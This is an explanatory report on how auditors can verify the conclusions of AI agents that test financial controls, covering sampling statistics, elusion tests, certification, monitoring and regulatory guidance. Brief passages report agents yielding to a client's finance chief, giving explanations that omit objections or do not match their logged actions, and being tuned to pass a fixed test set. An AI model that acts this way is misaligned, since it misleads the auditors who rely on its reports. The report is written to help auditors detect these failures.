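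The formula assumes a very large group, but the team has only 180 passes, and each recheck removes one of them from doubt. Suppose *F* of the 180 are false and the auditor draws 50, leaving 130 unchecked. The chance that the first false pass is among the unchecked ones is 130/180. Given that, the chance for the second is 129/179, and so on. The chance of missing all of them is therefore:

(130/180) × (129/179) × (128/178) × …, with *F* terms

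| False passes among the 180 | Chance that a sample of 50 contains none |
|---|---|
| 8 | 7.0% |
| 9 | 4.9% |
| 12 | 1.7% |

So if all 50 reperformances are clean, they rule out nine or more false passes with 95 percent confidence, but they don't rule out eight. A sample of 49 is slightly too small, because it would have a 5.3 percent chance of missing all nine. In the invented year, which had 12 false passes, a sample of 50 would contain about three of them on average.

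A sample can show that an agent isn't badly wrong, but stronger claims require rechecking far more of its passes. The team would have to recheck 140 of the 180 passes to rule out two or more false ones, and 171 to rule out even one.

### What to do when a recheck finds an error

Suppose one of the 50 rechecked passes turns out to be false. The auditor corrects that conclusion, but she still can't count the sample as clean or swap the control for another one. With one error in 50, the team can rule out only 15 or more false passes among the 180, whereas a clean sample would have let it rule out nine or more.

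An error's cause matters more than the new number. If the agent accepted a vague email because the approval field was blank, the team can find the other passes with blank approval fields and recheck them all. If a connector swapped the day and the month, every control that uses that connector is in doubt, including some where the swap did no harm. An error with no identifiable cause is more worrying because the team has nothing to search for.

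After rechecking the affected group, the team should draw a fresh sample from the conclusions outside it. The team should not just remove the group and treat the rest of the first sample as clean, because defining the group narrowly enough around the one error can make any sample look clean.

Extending the sample after finding an error can also lower the confidence in the result. A team that plans from the start to recheck 77 passes can find one error and still rule out nine or more false passes with 95 percent confidence. If the team instead plans to recheck 50, and extends to 77 only if it finds exactly one error, it has two chances to accept a bad agent. If nine passes were false, the team would accept the agent 7.6 percent of the time, so its confidence is only about 92 percent. The team should write down its rule for extending the sample before anyone opens a ticket.

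### Allowing for reviewers who miss errors

The calculation so far assumes that the reviewer recognises every false pass she rechecks. If she catches a share *s*, each recheck exposes an error with probability *p* × *s*, and the formula becomes:

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p* × *s*)

With *p* = 5 percent and *s* = 0.6, the product is 3 percent and the team needs 99 clean rechecks instead of 59. For the group of 180 passes, the number rises from 50 to 85.

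| Error rate to rule out | Reviewer catches every error | Catches 60% | Catches 31% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 49 | 96 |
| 5% | 59 | 99 | 192 |
| 1% | 299 | 498 | 965 |

The last column uses the rate at which Beck and colleagues' participants noticed figures that broke the rules. No one has measured *s* for auditors who recheck an agent's control tests, but 60 percent is plausible. In an earlier study by Grossman and Cormack, human reviewers found an average of 59.3 percent of the relevant documents in legal collections, with a range of 25.2 to 79.9 percent. Those reviewers read huge numbers of documents, so an auditor who spends 100 minutes on one control may do better. A team can estimate its own *s* by planting errors.

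Shortcuts also reduce *s*. Suppose the reviewer rechecks only five of a control's 25 tickets, chosen at random, and the false pass depends on a single ticket. She has a 20 percent chance of opening the right one, so *s* can't exceed 0.2. That lowers *p* × *s* to 1 percent, and the formula then gives a sample size of 299 controls when only 180 exist. She would do better to open every ticket where the agent interpreted something, plus a few straightforward ones in case a connector has misread the dates.

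The adjusted formula still assumes that the reviewer has the same chance of catching each error. If she and the agent both accept a supervisor's approval for access that only managers may approve, her *s* for that kind of error is zero, and rechecking all 180 passes wouldn't reveal those errors. She may also overturn a sound pass, so a second person should look at the original evidence before the team counts a disagreement as the agent's error.

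### Errors that share a cause

An agent that misreads a template will misread it everywhere it appears. The calculation for the 180 passes is still valid as long as the auditor draws whole controls at random, but these repeated errors affect how useful the result is.

Suppose eight controls receive their approvals by email, and the agent wrongly passed all eight but no others. A random sample of 50 would miss all eight 7 percent of the time. The team could then truthfully report that it had ruled out nine or more false passes, even though every conclusion about an email-based control was wrong.

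The arithmetic doesn't hold if the reviewer checks many results from a few controls. She might recheck all 100 attribute results on each of three controls, find no errors, and claim that 300 clean results rule out an error rate of 1 percent. But results within one control depend on the same instructions and often the same documents, so they aren't independent. The formula that converted Kohli's nine models into about two independent votes applies here too. If the errors within a control have a correlation of only 0.2, her 300 results are equivalent to 300 / (1 + 99 × 0.2), or about 14 independent ones.

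The usual remedy is stratification, which means dividing the passes into groups that are likely to fail together and sampling each group separately. For an agent, the obvious dividing lines are the type of control, the format of the evidence and the version of the agent. Here is one invented division by evidence:

| What the pass relies on | Passes | Rechecked | A clean result rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
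| Matching fields in system records | 120 | 25 | 13 or more false passes |
| Signed lists and other documents | 40 | 20 | 5 or more |
| Emails and other substitutes for a record | 20 | 20 | Any, if the reviewer catches every error |

This takes 65 rechecks instead of 50, and the limits for the first two groups are looser than the team might like. But it covers all of the email-based passes, whereas a simple random sample of 50 would include only about six of them. To estimate the overall error rate, the team has to weight each group's rate by the group's size, because it checked a much larger share of the email group than of the others.

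These calculations count every false pass equally, although a false pass on the second signature for large payments could cost far more than one on the approval of stationery orders. An auditor should therefore recheck every key control, and every control whose result depends mostly on judgement, however good the sample results are. Grossman and Cormack similarly argue that in a typical lawsuit, most relevant documents resemble each other and matter little, while a few unusual ones may matter a great deal, so a search that systematically misses the unusual ones is deficient whatever its score. They suggest adding targeted searches for these. An audit team can likewise look for passes with odd features, such as an approval at three in the morning, as long as it keeps them separate from the random sample.

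### What lawyers learned from sampling discarded documents

When an audit agent concludes that controls work and nobody reads those conclusions, auditors face a problem much like one lawyers have dealt with for more than a decade. In a large US lawsuit, each side must hand over the relevant documents, and software often helps pick them out of several million. Most of the rest are discarded unread. To check the discarded documents, lawyers use an elusion test, in which they draw a random sample and count the relevant ones.

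The samples are larger than an audit team's. According to a summary by the law firm Sidley, a court-appointed special master described samples of 1,000 to 2,400 documents as typical. *There Is No One Size Fits All Sample Size*, from ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, works through a case with three relevant documents in a sample of 1,078. That puts the share of relevant documents in the pile between 0.06 and 0.81 percent. In a pile of 100,000 documents, the lawyers may have missed between 60 and 810 relevant ones.

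An agent can have a low false-pass rate and still catch no failures. Grossman and Cormack imagine a review that discards every document in a collection where 1 percent are relevant. The share of relevant documents among the discards is only 1 percent, which looks excellent, but the review has found nothing. Similarly, an agent that passed all 200 controls in a year when four had failed would have a false-pass rate of 2 percent and would have caught no failures. The team should compare the estimated number of false passes with the number of failures the agent caught. If 50 rechecks turn up three false passes, the estimate for all 180 passed controls is about 11. Since the agent also caught 18 true exceptions, this suggests that it catches roughly 62 percent of failed controls, though the small sample makes the estimate rough.

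The elusion test also has a blind spot that matters for audit. ACEDS's *The Elusion Illusion and the AI Revolution* illustrates it with an invented collection of five million documents:

| | Documents | Estimated relevant |
|---|---|---|
| People read them and marked them relevant | 250,000 | 225,000 |
| People read them and marked them irrelevant | 750,000 | 300,000 |
| Nobody read them | 4,000,000 | 80,000 |

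A lawyer who samples only the unread documents assumes that the readers made no mistakes, and calculates that the search found 250,000 of 330,000 relevant documents, or 76 percent. Also sampling the documents the readers marked relevant and the ones they rejected lowers the estimate to 225,000 of 605,000, or 37 percent, because the readers rejected 300,000 relevant documents.

An audit team should sample the cases that a person has already cleared as well as the agent's unreviewed passes. The cleared cases include exceptions that a payables manager explained away and doubtful emails that the agent escalated and a hurried supervisor accepted. If the team rechecks only the unreviewed passes, it will never test those decisions.

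Cameron's *Gen AI TAR* examines a study that the law firm Redgrave published in June 2026, based on 45,004 documents from a public archive on opioid marketing. A team of 24 people reviewed documents using software that learned from their decisions. The standard check, which sampled the discard pile, indicated that the team had found 100 percent of the relevant documents. A random sample of the whole collection, read by an expert who hadn't seen the earlier results, gave an estimate of 64 percent. The standard check missed relevant documents that reviewers had wrongly rejected because those documents never entered the discard pile, and the software also learned from the reviewers' mistakes.

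In the same study, a generative AI tool found 88 percent of the relevant documents and took 18 hours of one lawyer's time, compared with 1,123 hours for the human team. The expert's own labels were imperfect, however. He first marked 73 of 1,000 sampled documents as relevant, then changed his mind about ten he had rejected after the researchers showed him the AI's reasoning. Cameron notes that nobody can tell whether the AI corrected him or merely persuaded him, and that the researchers never tested whether its reasoning could also change his mind about the 73. An audit team will have the same problem if its rechecker reads the agent's explanation before she decides.

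Some critics of elusion tests have an interest in the outcome. *Comparison of Tools and Methods for Technology Assisted Review* (2024) found that a method called continuous active learning did better than a commercial provider's competing process on every measure. Two of its authors, Grossman and Cormack, own the trademark on that method. According to ACEDS, the provider's elusion-based figures in that study overstated the share of relevant documents found by 16 to 36 percentage points. The ACEDS article's author advises plaintiffs' lawyers, who benefit when courts demand stricter checks. Redgrave's interests, if any, are different. Keeling, in *Results Are In*, summarises the Redgrave study on the website of Relativity, which sells both of the tools it compared. Yet the study found the same flaw, which follows from simple arithmetic. ACEDS also reports that judges in two large US cases,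 over Uber and insulin prices, refused to accept an elusion sample alone and required samples of all three groups.

### Combining a small human sample with many machine results

Rechecking an agent's conclusions takes a lot of work, but its results on the remaining controls are already available. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to combine the rechecks with those results. People check a small random sample and use the average difference between their answers and the machine's to correct the machine's average over everything else. The method makes no assumption about how accurate the machine is.

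Suppose the team wants to know how many of the 200 controls lack the evidence for a pass. In the invented year, the true answer is 30. An auditor reperforms a random 50, drawn from both passes and exceptions. The sample happens to include seven of the agent's 20 exceptions, all of them correct, and three false passes. Using only her own work, she would find that 10 of the 50 controls, or 20 percent, lack the evidence, and estimate that 40 of the 200 do.

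The agent's other results show that her sample had a higher rate of exceptions than the rest of the controls. Among the 150 controls she didn't check, the agent reported 13 exceptions, or 8.7 percent. In her sample, it missed three in 50, or 6 percent. Adding the two rates gives 14.7 percent, or about 29 controls, which is much closer to the true number.

*Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general formula, which in audit terms is:

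estimate = *λ* × (agent's rate in the unchecked group) + average of (person's result − *λ* × agent's result) in the checked group

A result is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, and *λ* sets how much weight the agent's results get. The example used *λ* = 1. With *λ* = 0, the formula uses only the human sample. For any fixed *λ*, the estimate is right on average even if the agent is biased. But *PPI++* (2023) warns that if the machine's results are inaccurate, the original method can produce a wider range of uncertainty than the human sample alone. It therefore chooses *λ* from the data, so that a poor agent gets little weight.

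This method has limited use for an internal audit team. The team most needs to know how many of the 180 passes are false, but the agent gave all 180 the same answer, so its answers add nothing to an estimate based on the human sample alone. The method can help only if it uses something that varies among the passes, such as a second model's assessments or the agent's stated confidence. Evidence is mixed on whether stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

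The method also relies on the person's answers being correct, so it can't correct for errors the reviewer misses. The usual way of calculating its range of uncertainty fails when the sample contains no errors, because the checked results then show no variation. A team with a clean sample of 50 should use the calculation for a finite group instead. Prediction-powered inference is better suited to estimating error rates across the year's 20,000 attribute results, if the team accounts for errors that share a cause.

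The closest published application to auditing is *Risk-limiting Financial Audits via Weighted Sampling without Replacement* (2023). It concerns the total value of a set of transactions, some of which a company may have misstated. An AI system predicts how accurate each recorded value is, and the auditor checks transactions one at a time. After each check, the method updates each remaining transaction's chance of being selected next, and the auditor stops once the remaining uncertainty is small enough. The calculation stays valid however often she looks at the results, so she can extend the sample after a disappointing start. Adapting the method to controls would require a monetary value for each false pass, which is mostly a guess.

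### Testing before release

Rechecks reveal errors only after the agent has made them. Grossman and Cormack advise lawyers to establish that a tool works before using it and to validate each use afterwards, adding that "[n]either is a substitute for the other." They compare this with surgery, which calls for both a procedure with a good record and tests on each patient after the operation.

The FRC calls this advance check "certification". It was writing for external audit firms, whose quality management standard requires reasonable assurance that their staff follow professional standards. That standard doesn't bind an internal audit function, but it can easily follow the same steps. A firm certifies a tool for a particular use, so an agent certified to test access approvals needs separate certification to test bank reconciliations. The firm evaluates the tool's inputs and design as far as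 it can, and tests more heavily where a vendor won't reveal how a component works.

The FRC suggests testing ordinary cases, edge cases and a diverse range of cases, as well as cases aimed at known weaknesses such as overconfidence. For the payables agent, an ordinary case might be a completed ticket, an edge case might be an approval one minute after access began, and a diverse range might include tickets from several departments and systems.

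Certification has a great advantage over rechecking live work because the team can choose controls it knows have failed. If the agent catches all 59 of the failed controls it is given, the formula rules out a miss rate of 5 percent or more for controls like those. If it catches all 30 of 30, the limit is 9.5 percent. A team that finds 20 failures a year would need three years of old files to collect 59, so it may have to add copies of sound files altered to show a failure. Old files are also limited to the failures that human testers noticed.

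The FRC says the number and seriousness of errors a firm can tolerate depend on how the firm will use the output and how much human review will follow, and it sets no pass mark. In its board minutes example, the firm would have tolerated fewer errors if the auditor didn't also have to read the minutes.

Before full certification, a firm may release a tool to a few teams. The FRC notes that these teams often perform the alternative procedures in full alongside the tool. An internal audit team could have a person and the agent each test the same 40 controls for one quarter, without seeing each other's results. A third person would then settle the disagreements from the original evidence. The third person should also reperform some of the controls where the first person and the agent agreed, because both may have accepted the same misleading email.

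The person's results shouldn't automatically count as correct. Grossman and Cormack propose a more convincing comparison between two equally qualified human teams, which they say nobody had yet used in legal review. One team's answers serve as the standard for measuring how well the other team does. If the agent does as well as the second team against that standard, it is probably no worse than the people it replaces, though both may still miss more than the chief audit executive would like.

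### Monitoring and changes to the model

A certified agent needs further checks, because the work and the software both change. The FRC recommends monitoring the quality and consistency of a tool's output, patterns in its failures and any unexpected behaviour. It lists five reasons to certify a tool again:

- updates to components or inputs materially alter its performance;
- the firm wants to use it for something materially different;
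- people observe problems with its performance;
- auditing standards, regulatory guidance or the firm's own policies change;
- a certain amount of time has passed.

A small team can monitor its agent by reperforming five randomly chosen passes a month. If it finds no errors in a year, it has 60 correct passes, just enough for the simple formula to rule out an error rate of 5 percent, provided the reviewer catches every error. This works only if the agent stayed the same all year, because passes sampled before a change don't show how often the changed agent is wrong.

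If the vendor replaces the model in July, as in the earlier example, the 30 clean rechecks from January to June still support the old version's conclusions, with a limit of 9.5 percent, but they are not evidence about the new version. The team has to start counting again, and by December it has another 30 clean rechecks and the same loose limit for the second half of the year.

The same applies to a single yearly sample. If 81 of the 180 passes came from the old model and 99 from the new one, the team needs 36 clean reperformances from the first group and 44 from the second to rule out five or more false passes in each. The total is 80, compared with 50 if one version had produced all 180 passes. A change to the agent's instructions or a connector can have the same effect as a new model.

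The team can't know whether an update altered the agent's performance without testing it, even if the vendor describes the update as minor. The FRC recommends monitoring updates, including those from third parties, and controlling whether and how they reach the firm's tools. One way to test an update is to rerun known cases, as Uniqus Consultech recommends. Before switching, the team should run the old version on these cases twice, because an agent may change some of its answers between runs even without an update. Suppose the old version changes two of 60 answers between runs. If the new version changes three, the update may have had no effect, but if it changes 12, the update probably affected the agent's answers.

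The fixed set should grow over time. The practitioners Park and colleagues interviewed wanted to know whether they could reproduce a failure after someone had tried to fix it. When an audit team corrects the instruction that let the agent accept "fine by me, go ahead", it should rerun the agent on that ticket and keep the ticket in the set for every later version. The team should also add new cases from time to time, because a vendor or tester who keeps adjusting the agent until it passes the same 60 tickets may improve its answers only on those tickets.

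## What external auditors and regulators can rely on

In January, the hypothetical company's external auditor asks to see the payables test. If she can use it, she won't have to test as many access grants herself. She didn't choose the agent, can't change its instructions, and may get only an hour with the tester. She has to judge from the file and a few checks of her own whether she can rely on the agent's conclusion that the control works.

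### Reliance and accountability

Reliance means using another party's conclusion in place of work one would otherwise do. The external auditor relies on the payables test if she accepts its passing result and tests fewer grants than she had planned. If she reads the workpaper only to learn how the department operates and then tests her own sample of 25 grants, she hasn't relied on its conclusion.

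Relying on a conclusion does not transfer accountability for it. In an August letter to the PCAOB, the IIA (2026) stresses that "reliance is not delegation" and that the external auditor alone is responsible for reporting on the accounts. If the conclusion that the payables control works is wrong, the chief audit executive answers to the board for having reported it, and the external auditor is still responsible for relying on it.

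Companies have a financial interest in producing tests that external auditors can use, because the auditors may otherwise have to repeat much of the work. The IIA's letter cites a 2025 KPMG study in which most respondents spent over 60 percent of their internal audit hours on SOX compliance.

### The PCAOB's conditions

The PCAOB's AS 2201 lets external auditors use work by internal auditors, other company staff, and outsiders working for management or the audit committee. The external auditors can use tests these people have already done or have them help directly. AS 2201 refers to a separate standard, *AS 2605*, for the criteria on internal auditors.

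The external auditor must assess the competence and objectivity of the people whose work she wants to use. Competence means having enough understanding and knowledge to do the assigned tasks well, and objectivity means being able to do them impartially and with intellectual honesty. The more of both she finds, the more of the work she may use, but neither makes up for a lack of the other. She can't use the work of a tester who can't read an access log or who won't report a finding that would embarrass the payables manager.

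The external auditor also needs to do more of her own work as the risk associated with a control rises. She might accept internal audit's tests of routine access approvals but test the controls over journal entries herself, because managers can use those entries to override other controls. The December 2026 amendments to AS 2201 leave all these conditions unchanged.

*Using the Work of Internal Auditors*, a parallel US standard, adds a third condition, that the internal audit function takes a systematic and disciplined approach, including quality control. This condition suits agents fairly well because a team's procedures for testing and monitoring its agent are a form of quality control.

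External auditors haven't always followed these rules even when people did all the testing. IIA Nederland's *The PCAOB monitors compliance with Auditing Standard No. 5* describes inspections under an earlier version of AS 2201. In some cases, the PCAOB found that auditors had done little or nothing to assess whether the people whose work they used were competent to do it.

### Competence and objectivity when an agent did the testing

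The PCAOB defines both qualities in terms of a "person". The natural reading is that an agent is a tool, so the external auditor should assess the people who instructed it, ran it and reviewed its results.

This works if those people did enough for their competence to affect the outcome. A supervisor who reperforms the payables test uses her knowledge of access tickets to do it. If an equally qualified supervisor spends 82 seconds on each control, her knowledge has almost no effect on the results. An external auditor who uses those results is relying on the agent, and the definitions in AS 2201 don't cover how to assess an agent.

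She could still ask the questions that the definitions were meant to answer:

| | If a person tested the control | If an agent tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | What are his qualifications, and does he know payables? | How often did this version catch failures in similar controls that the team knew had failed? |
| Objectivity | Whom does he report to, and has he worked in payables? | Who can edit its instructions, and who can ask it to reconsider a result? |
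| Risk of the control | How much damage could a failure do? | How much damage could a failure do, and how far does the pass depend on interpretation? |

The team's tests before release and its later rechecks can provide the evidence called for in the right-hand column, if they cover the same kind of control and the same version of the agent. A tester's professional certificate can't provide this evidence.

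An agent follows the instructions of whoever configures it, so it may not be objective even though it has no bonus or friendships to protect. If the finance department's software staff can edit the prompt, the people under audit can change the test. The IIA argues that internal audit must report directly to the governing body to preserve its objectivity, but that reporting line only protects the auditors from pressure and doesn't stop anyone from editing a prompt. The external auditor should ask who can edit the prompt and who can send the agent messages, since some of Wang's models gave way to the client's finance chief.

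KPMG's *Agentic AI workflows in financial reporting* (2026) warns that a single flaw in a shared model can affect every agent that uses it. Suppose the payables department has an agent that approves access, internal audit has one that tests the approvals, and the external auditor has one that rechecks the tests, all using the same model. If all three mistakenly treat "fine by me, go ahead" as an approval, their results will agree but be wrong. Kohli's results suggest that choosing different vendors may not help much. Someone at the external audit firm should therefore open some of the original records without using an agent.

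She would learn most from rechecking the controls that the agent passed by interpreting evidence, such as the one that rests on the manager's email. If she finds nothing wrong with several of these passes, she has more reason to rely on the agent's results for simpler controls. She can also consider internal audit's own rechecks if she can see who did them and how.

### What the IIA wants the PCAOB to change

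In June 2026, the PCAOB asked for public comment on its standard setting, including questions about AI. In its reply, the IIA called AS 2605 "not fit for purpose in an AI environment". It argued that the standard's criteria predate internal auditors' use of AI and provide no framework for evaluating evidence produced with technology. The PCAOB had not listed the use of internal auditors among its potential priorities, and the IIA asked it to do so.

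The IIA wants external auditors to judge an internal audit function by whether it conforms to the *Global Internal Audit Standards*, and to be able to use the function's external quality assessment under Standard 8.4, which is done by an outsider. It also asks that the same criteria for supervising, documenting and evaluating AI-assisted work apply to external auditors and the internal auditors whose work they use.

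It would be sensible to use the same criteria to decide when an external auditor must recheck results from her own agent and from internal audit's. Conformance with the standards is less useful as a measure of an agent, because a function can have an independent chief audit executive and well-trained staff and still use an agent that misreads emails. A quality assessment completed before the team adopted the agent can't cover it. A later one could, if the assessor checked some of the agent's passes that nobody had questioned against the original evidence.

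The IIA also has an interest in the outcome, because its proposals would make its own standards the benchmark and its certificate a sign of competence. The letter discusses AI-enabled tools in general and does not say how many of an agent's conclusions a person should check.

### What the audit file must contain

A competent stranger should be able to repeat the payables test from the file. Each of these records answers a question she might otherwise be unable to settle:

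| Record | In the payables test | What she can't tell without it |
|---|---|---|
| The original evidence, and the version the agent received | The ticket dated 3 April, and the text "03/04" that the connector passed on | Whether the agent or the connector misread the date |
| The agent's instructions | The four attributes and the rule for blank approval fields | Whether the agent ignored "before access began" or never received it |
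| The model, version and settings | The version in use that day and the systems it could search | Which other results a faulty version may have affected |
| Each determination with its source | A link from the third attribute to the email in its full thread | Which message the agent treated as the approval |
| Escalations and the replies | The agent's question about the email, who answered it and why | Whether a person or the agent accepted the email |
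| The reviewer's own work and changes | The tickets she opened, her own answers and any results she overturned | Whether "reviewed" meant 100 minutes or 82 seconds |

The team should keep a copy of the evidence as well as a link to it, because employees edit tickets and companies delete old emails.

Guidance on management's use of AI calls for similar records. For high-impact processes, COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) suggests logging prompts, outputs, system messages, the model version, its parameters and any plugins. KPMG asks how a company retains and reviews logs of an agent's key actions. It also asks whether each agent has its own user ID, because shared accounts weaken the audit trail. If the payables agent logs in under the tester's name, the email system can't show which of them opened the message.

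Keeping every record for 20,000 attribute results could make the important ones hard to find. COSO describes the goal as "traceability, not paperwork". The FRC's *AI in audit* (2025), written for external auditors, warns that too much documentation can take time from more useful work. It also says that an auditor who checks all of a tool's outputs against the cited sources may need to document less about the tool itself, and it distinguishes what belongs in each audit file from what a firm may keep centrally.

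The same reasoning applies to internal audit. If a tester has reperformed all 25 grants, that work supports the conclusion, and the agent's settings matter little for that control. If nobody rechecked a pass, the agent's records are the only account of how the test was done, so the team should keep them in full. The team could store one copy of the agent's version history and pre-release test results for all 200 controls.

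### Why stated reasoning is not proof

Many agents write an explanation of how they reached a result, but the explanation may not match what they did. A reviewer can check it against the action log, in which ordinary software creates an entry each time the agent opens a file or searches a system. For example, the payables agent might write, "I compared the approver with the list of authorised approvers, and she was on it." If the log contains no entry for the list, that statement is probably false.

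A language model writes its explanation as it writes everything else, by generating text that fits what came before, so the explanation may not match the computation that produced the pass. The agent could have passed the grant because most grants pass, then written the kind of reason that usually accompanies a pass.

Wang's experiment provides some evidence of this, since agents usually left the objection out when they explained why they had changed an estimate. COSO lists opaque reasoning among the risks of generative AI and advises companies to treat the technology's outputs as claims that need validation. That advice also applies to an agent's explanations, because they are outputs too.

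The action log can't show that the agent read the right line of the list or used the version in force in March, so the external auditor has to open the list herself.

A team can test an agent's explanation by changing the evidence. Suppose the agent says it passed the grant because of the manager's email. The tester removes the email from a copy of the file and runs the test several times. If the agent still passes the grant every time, the pass didn't depend on the email. If the agent now reports an exception, the email mattered, though the tester still has to decide whether the email was an approval.

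An agent's stated reasoning is still worth keeping because it shows a reviewer where to look. If the reasoning doesn't match the action log, that is a good reason to reperform the test. But the reasoning shouldn't count as evidence that the control passed.

### What COSO and KPMG ask for

COSO, a group sponsored by five professional bodies including the IIA, publishes the best-known framework for internal control. Its February 2026 guidance applies that framework to generative AI. The guidance is for managers, internal auditors and external auditors, but most of its examples concern AI that a company uses in its own operations.

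COSO uses "AI reliance" in a narrower sense than the one above. Reliance occurs when management depends on an AI system's output as part of the evidence that a control over financial reporting is well designed or operates effectively. If the payables agent's pass feeds into management's SOX assessment, this definition would appear to cover it. COSO then expects three things:

- a record of the prompt, configuration and model version;
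- a clear rationale for any sampling, and a record of how people resolved exceptions;
- enough retained evidence to support the control's design and operation.

COSO expects less evidence when a company doesn't rely on the AI. In its example, an AI suggests which accounting entries match which documents, and a person repeats the matching "on all or a sample of items". Repeating all of the matching removes the reliance on the AI, but repeating a sample may not. If the person rechecks five matches and finds no errors, that rules out only error rates above about 45 percent, at 95 percent confidence, and the company would still be relying on the AI for every unchecked match.

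COSO lists five validation methods, to be combined according to risk: human review, tests on prepared cases, comparison with other models or fixed algorithms, continuous monitoring of outputs, and independent validation by a third party. Human review can range from full reperformance to "risk-based sampling of exceptions". Sampling only exceptions is a poor way to check an agent that tests controls, because the controls it wrongly passes don't appear among the exceptions.

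One of COSO's case examples shows why prepared test cases need variety. A legal team used AI to find termination clauses in supplier contracts. The AI was accurate on clean PDFs but much less so on scanned faxes, and a vendor's update to the text-recognition software later made it less accurate. An audit agent that does well on completed tickets could also do badly on emails. COSO recommends that different people configure an AI system and approve its output. In a small audit team, this would mean that the tester who writes the prompt doesn't sign the workpaper.

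KPMG also wrote its paper for management. KPMG asks companies to test agents on both expected and unusual cases, compare their output with "known-good baselines", and examine how agents affect one another. A baseline for the payables agent might be the results of last year's test, if a careful person performed it and a second person rechecked the answers. KPMG also recommends monitoring for changes in performance and keeping a way for people to stop an agent.

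Many software vendors give customers a SOC 1 report, in which an independent auditor examines the vendor's controls that affect customers' financial reporting. KPMG says that a standard report may not cover all of the risks that agents introduce, and that managing those risks may increasingly depend on checks by the customer's own staff. AI certifications can help a company evaluate a vendor's governance, but they generally don't address the specific risks in a financial process. An internal audit team therefore can't use its vendor's certificate to show an external auditor that the payables pass is right.

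Neither COSO nor KPMG states a minimum accuracy or a number of results to recheck. Two companies could follow both documents, one reperforming 50 tests that its agent marked as passed and the other five, and an external auditor would have to judge which had done enough.

### The FRC's November 2026 guidance on independence

An external auditor's own AI agents can also affect whether others can rely on her. On 16 November, the FRC published guidance for external audit firms that share insights from AI and other technology with the companies they audit. Wraight (2026) reports in *FRC sets out independence risks when auditors share AI-derived insights* that the guidance explains existing ethical requirements and adds no new ones. Auditors had asked for help applying the FRC's Ethical Standard to specific situations, according to Umesh (2026) in *FRC issues guidance on AI use and auditor independence*.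 The guidance covers both telling a company about an insight and giving it access to technology to generate its own.

The risk is greater when the work behind an insight isn't part of the audit of the accounts. The FRC identifies four threats:

- a management threat, if the auditor's insights effectively give it a part in running the company;
- a self-review threat, if the auditor may later have to assess its own work;
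- a self-interest threat, for example if the auditor seems to be showing off technology to win more business;
- a familiarity threat, if the auditor seems too close to management.

Suppose the external auditor's agent reads all 400 payables grants and finds 20 late approvals that amount to a significant deficiency. Wraight reports that communications required by auditing standards don't threaten independence, so the auditor can report the deficiency to the audit committee. But if she also regularly offers advice on unrelated matters, such as cutting travel costs, a reasonable outsider might doubt her independence from management. The FRC doesn't expect auditors to document a formal assessment of every insight.

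The guidance doesn't bind internal auditors, but it could affect the tools they use. If the external audit firm lets internal audit test controls with the firm's agent, the firm may later want to use those tests in its own audit. It would then be judging the output of its own technology, which looks very like a self-review threat. An internal audit team offered such a tool should ask about this before accepting, since using it could make the team's work less useful to the external auditor.

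### Whether auditing standards need new rules

Regulators have mostly explained how existing standards apply to AI instead of writing new ones. In a statement published in PQ Magazine, the FRC's Mark Babington said that the fundamental principle of the regulatory framework stays the same as technology changes. DAC Beachcroft, a law firm, reads the FRC's March guidance as not reducing the duties under auditing standards and the common law.

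The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), whose standards external auditors use in many countries, consulted more than 240 participants from six continents in 2025. Grant Thornton Malta's *AI And Technology In Audit* (2026) reports that participants considered the IAASB's quality management standards a strong foundation for handling technology but wanted more practical help. In November 2026, the IAASB published the first of four guides on AI-enabled tools, none of which will add requirements. The other three should follow during 2027.

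The best argument for keeping the existing standards is that they describe what an auditor must achieve, whatever tools she uses. A false pass already breaches the requirement for sufficient evidence, whether a person, a spreadsheet or an agent produced it. Detailed rules would also become outdated quickly. A rule written for agents that read one ticket at a time might make little sense for next year's product. If the rules set a fixed number of rechecks, teams could meet it by choosing easy controls. The PCAOB's earlier inspections provide some support for this view, because the external auditors who failed to assess other people's competence were already required to do so.

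The best argument for new rules is that neutral wording can overlook how agents change testing. When a person tests a control, someone has looked at the evidence before a reviewer sees the result. When an agent tests it, the reviewer may be the first person to look, or nobody may look at all. A standard that simply requires "review" doesn't distinguish between these situations. Auditors also can't use the PCAOB's definition of a competent person to judge an agent's error rate. Without a common measure, a careful team has no agreed way to show that its work deserves more reliance than a careless team's.

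The two camps disagree less than this suggests. The IIA wants AS 2605 rewritten, but for AI it supports doing research first and setting standards only where the research shows that existing ones fall short. The IAASB considers its quality management standards sound, but in August 2026 it proposed significant revisions to three other standards, on responses to risk, audit evidence and analytical procedures. According to Grant Thornton Malta, the changes would strengthen the requirements on whether information is relevant and reliable enough to serve as evidence, without naming particular technologies.

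A narrow disclosure rule could address much of the case for change without prescribing a method. It might require each audit file to state how many of an agent's determinations a person reperformed from the original evidence, how the team chose them, and how many results changed. The external auditor of the invented company would then know whether rechecks had confirmed 50 passes or five. The rule would still work if the agents changed. Requiring the team to explain its choices would make it harder to recheck only easy controls, but the rule wouldn't ensure that the rechecks were careful.

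Regulators still have little inspection evidence to guide their choice. DataSnipper, which sells audit software, reports that FRC inspections do not yet reflect the use of AI on audit files, partly because inspections run about a year behind and partly because firms first used generative AI mostly for office tasks. It says the FRC planned to review generative AI at eight large UK firms later in 2026. That review concerns external audit, so it would not show how well internal audit teams check their agents.
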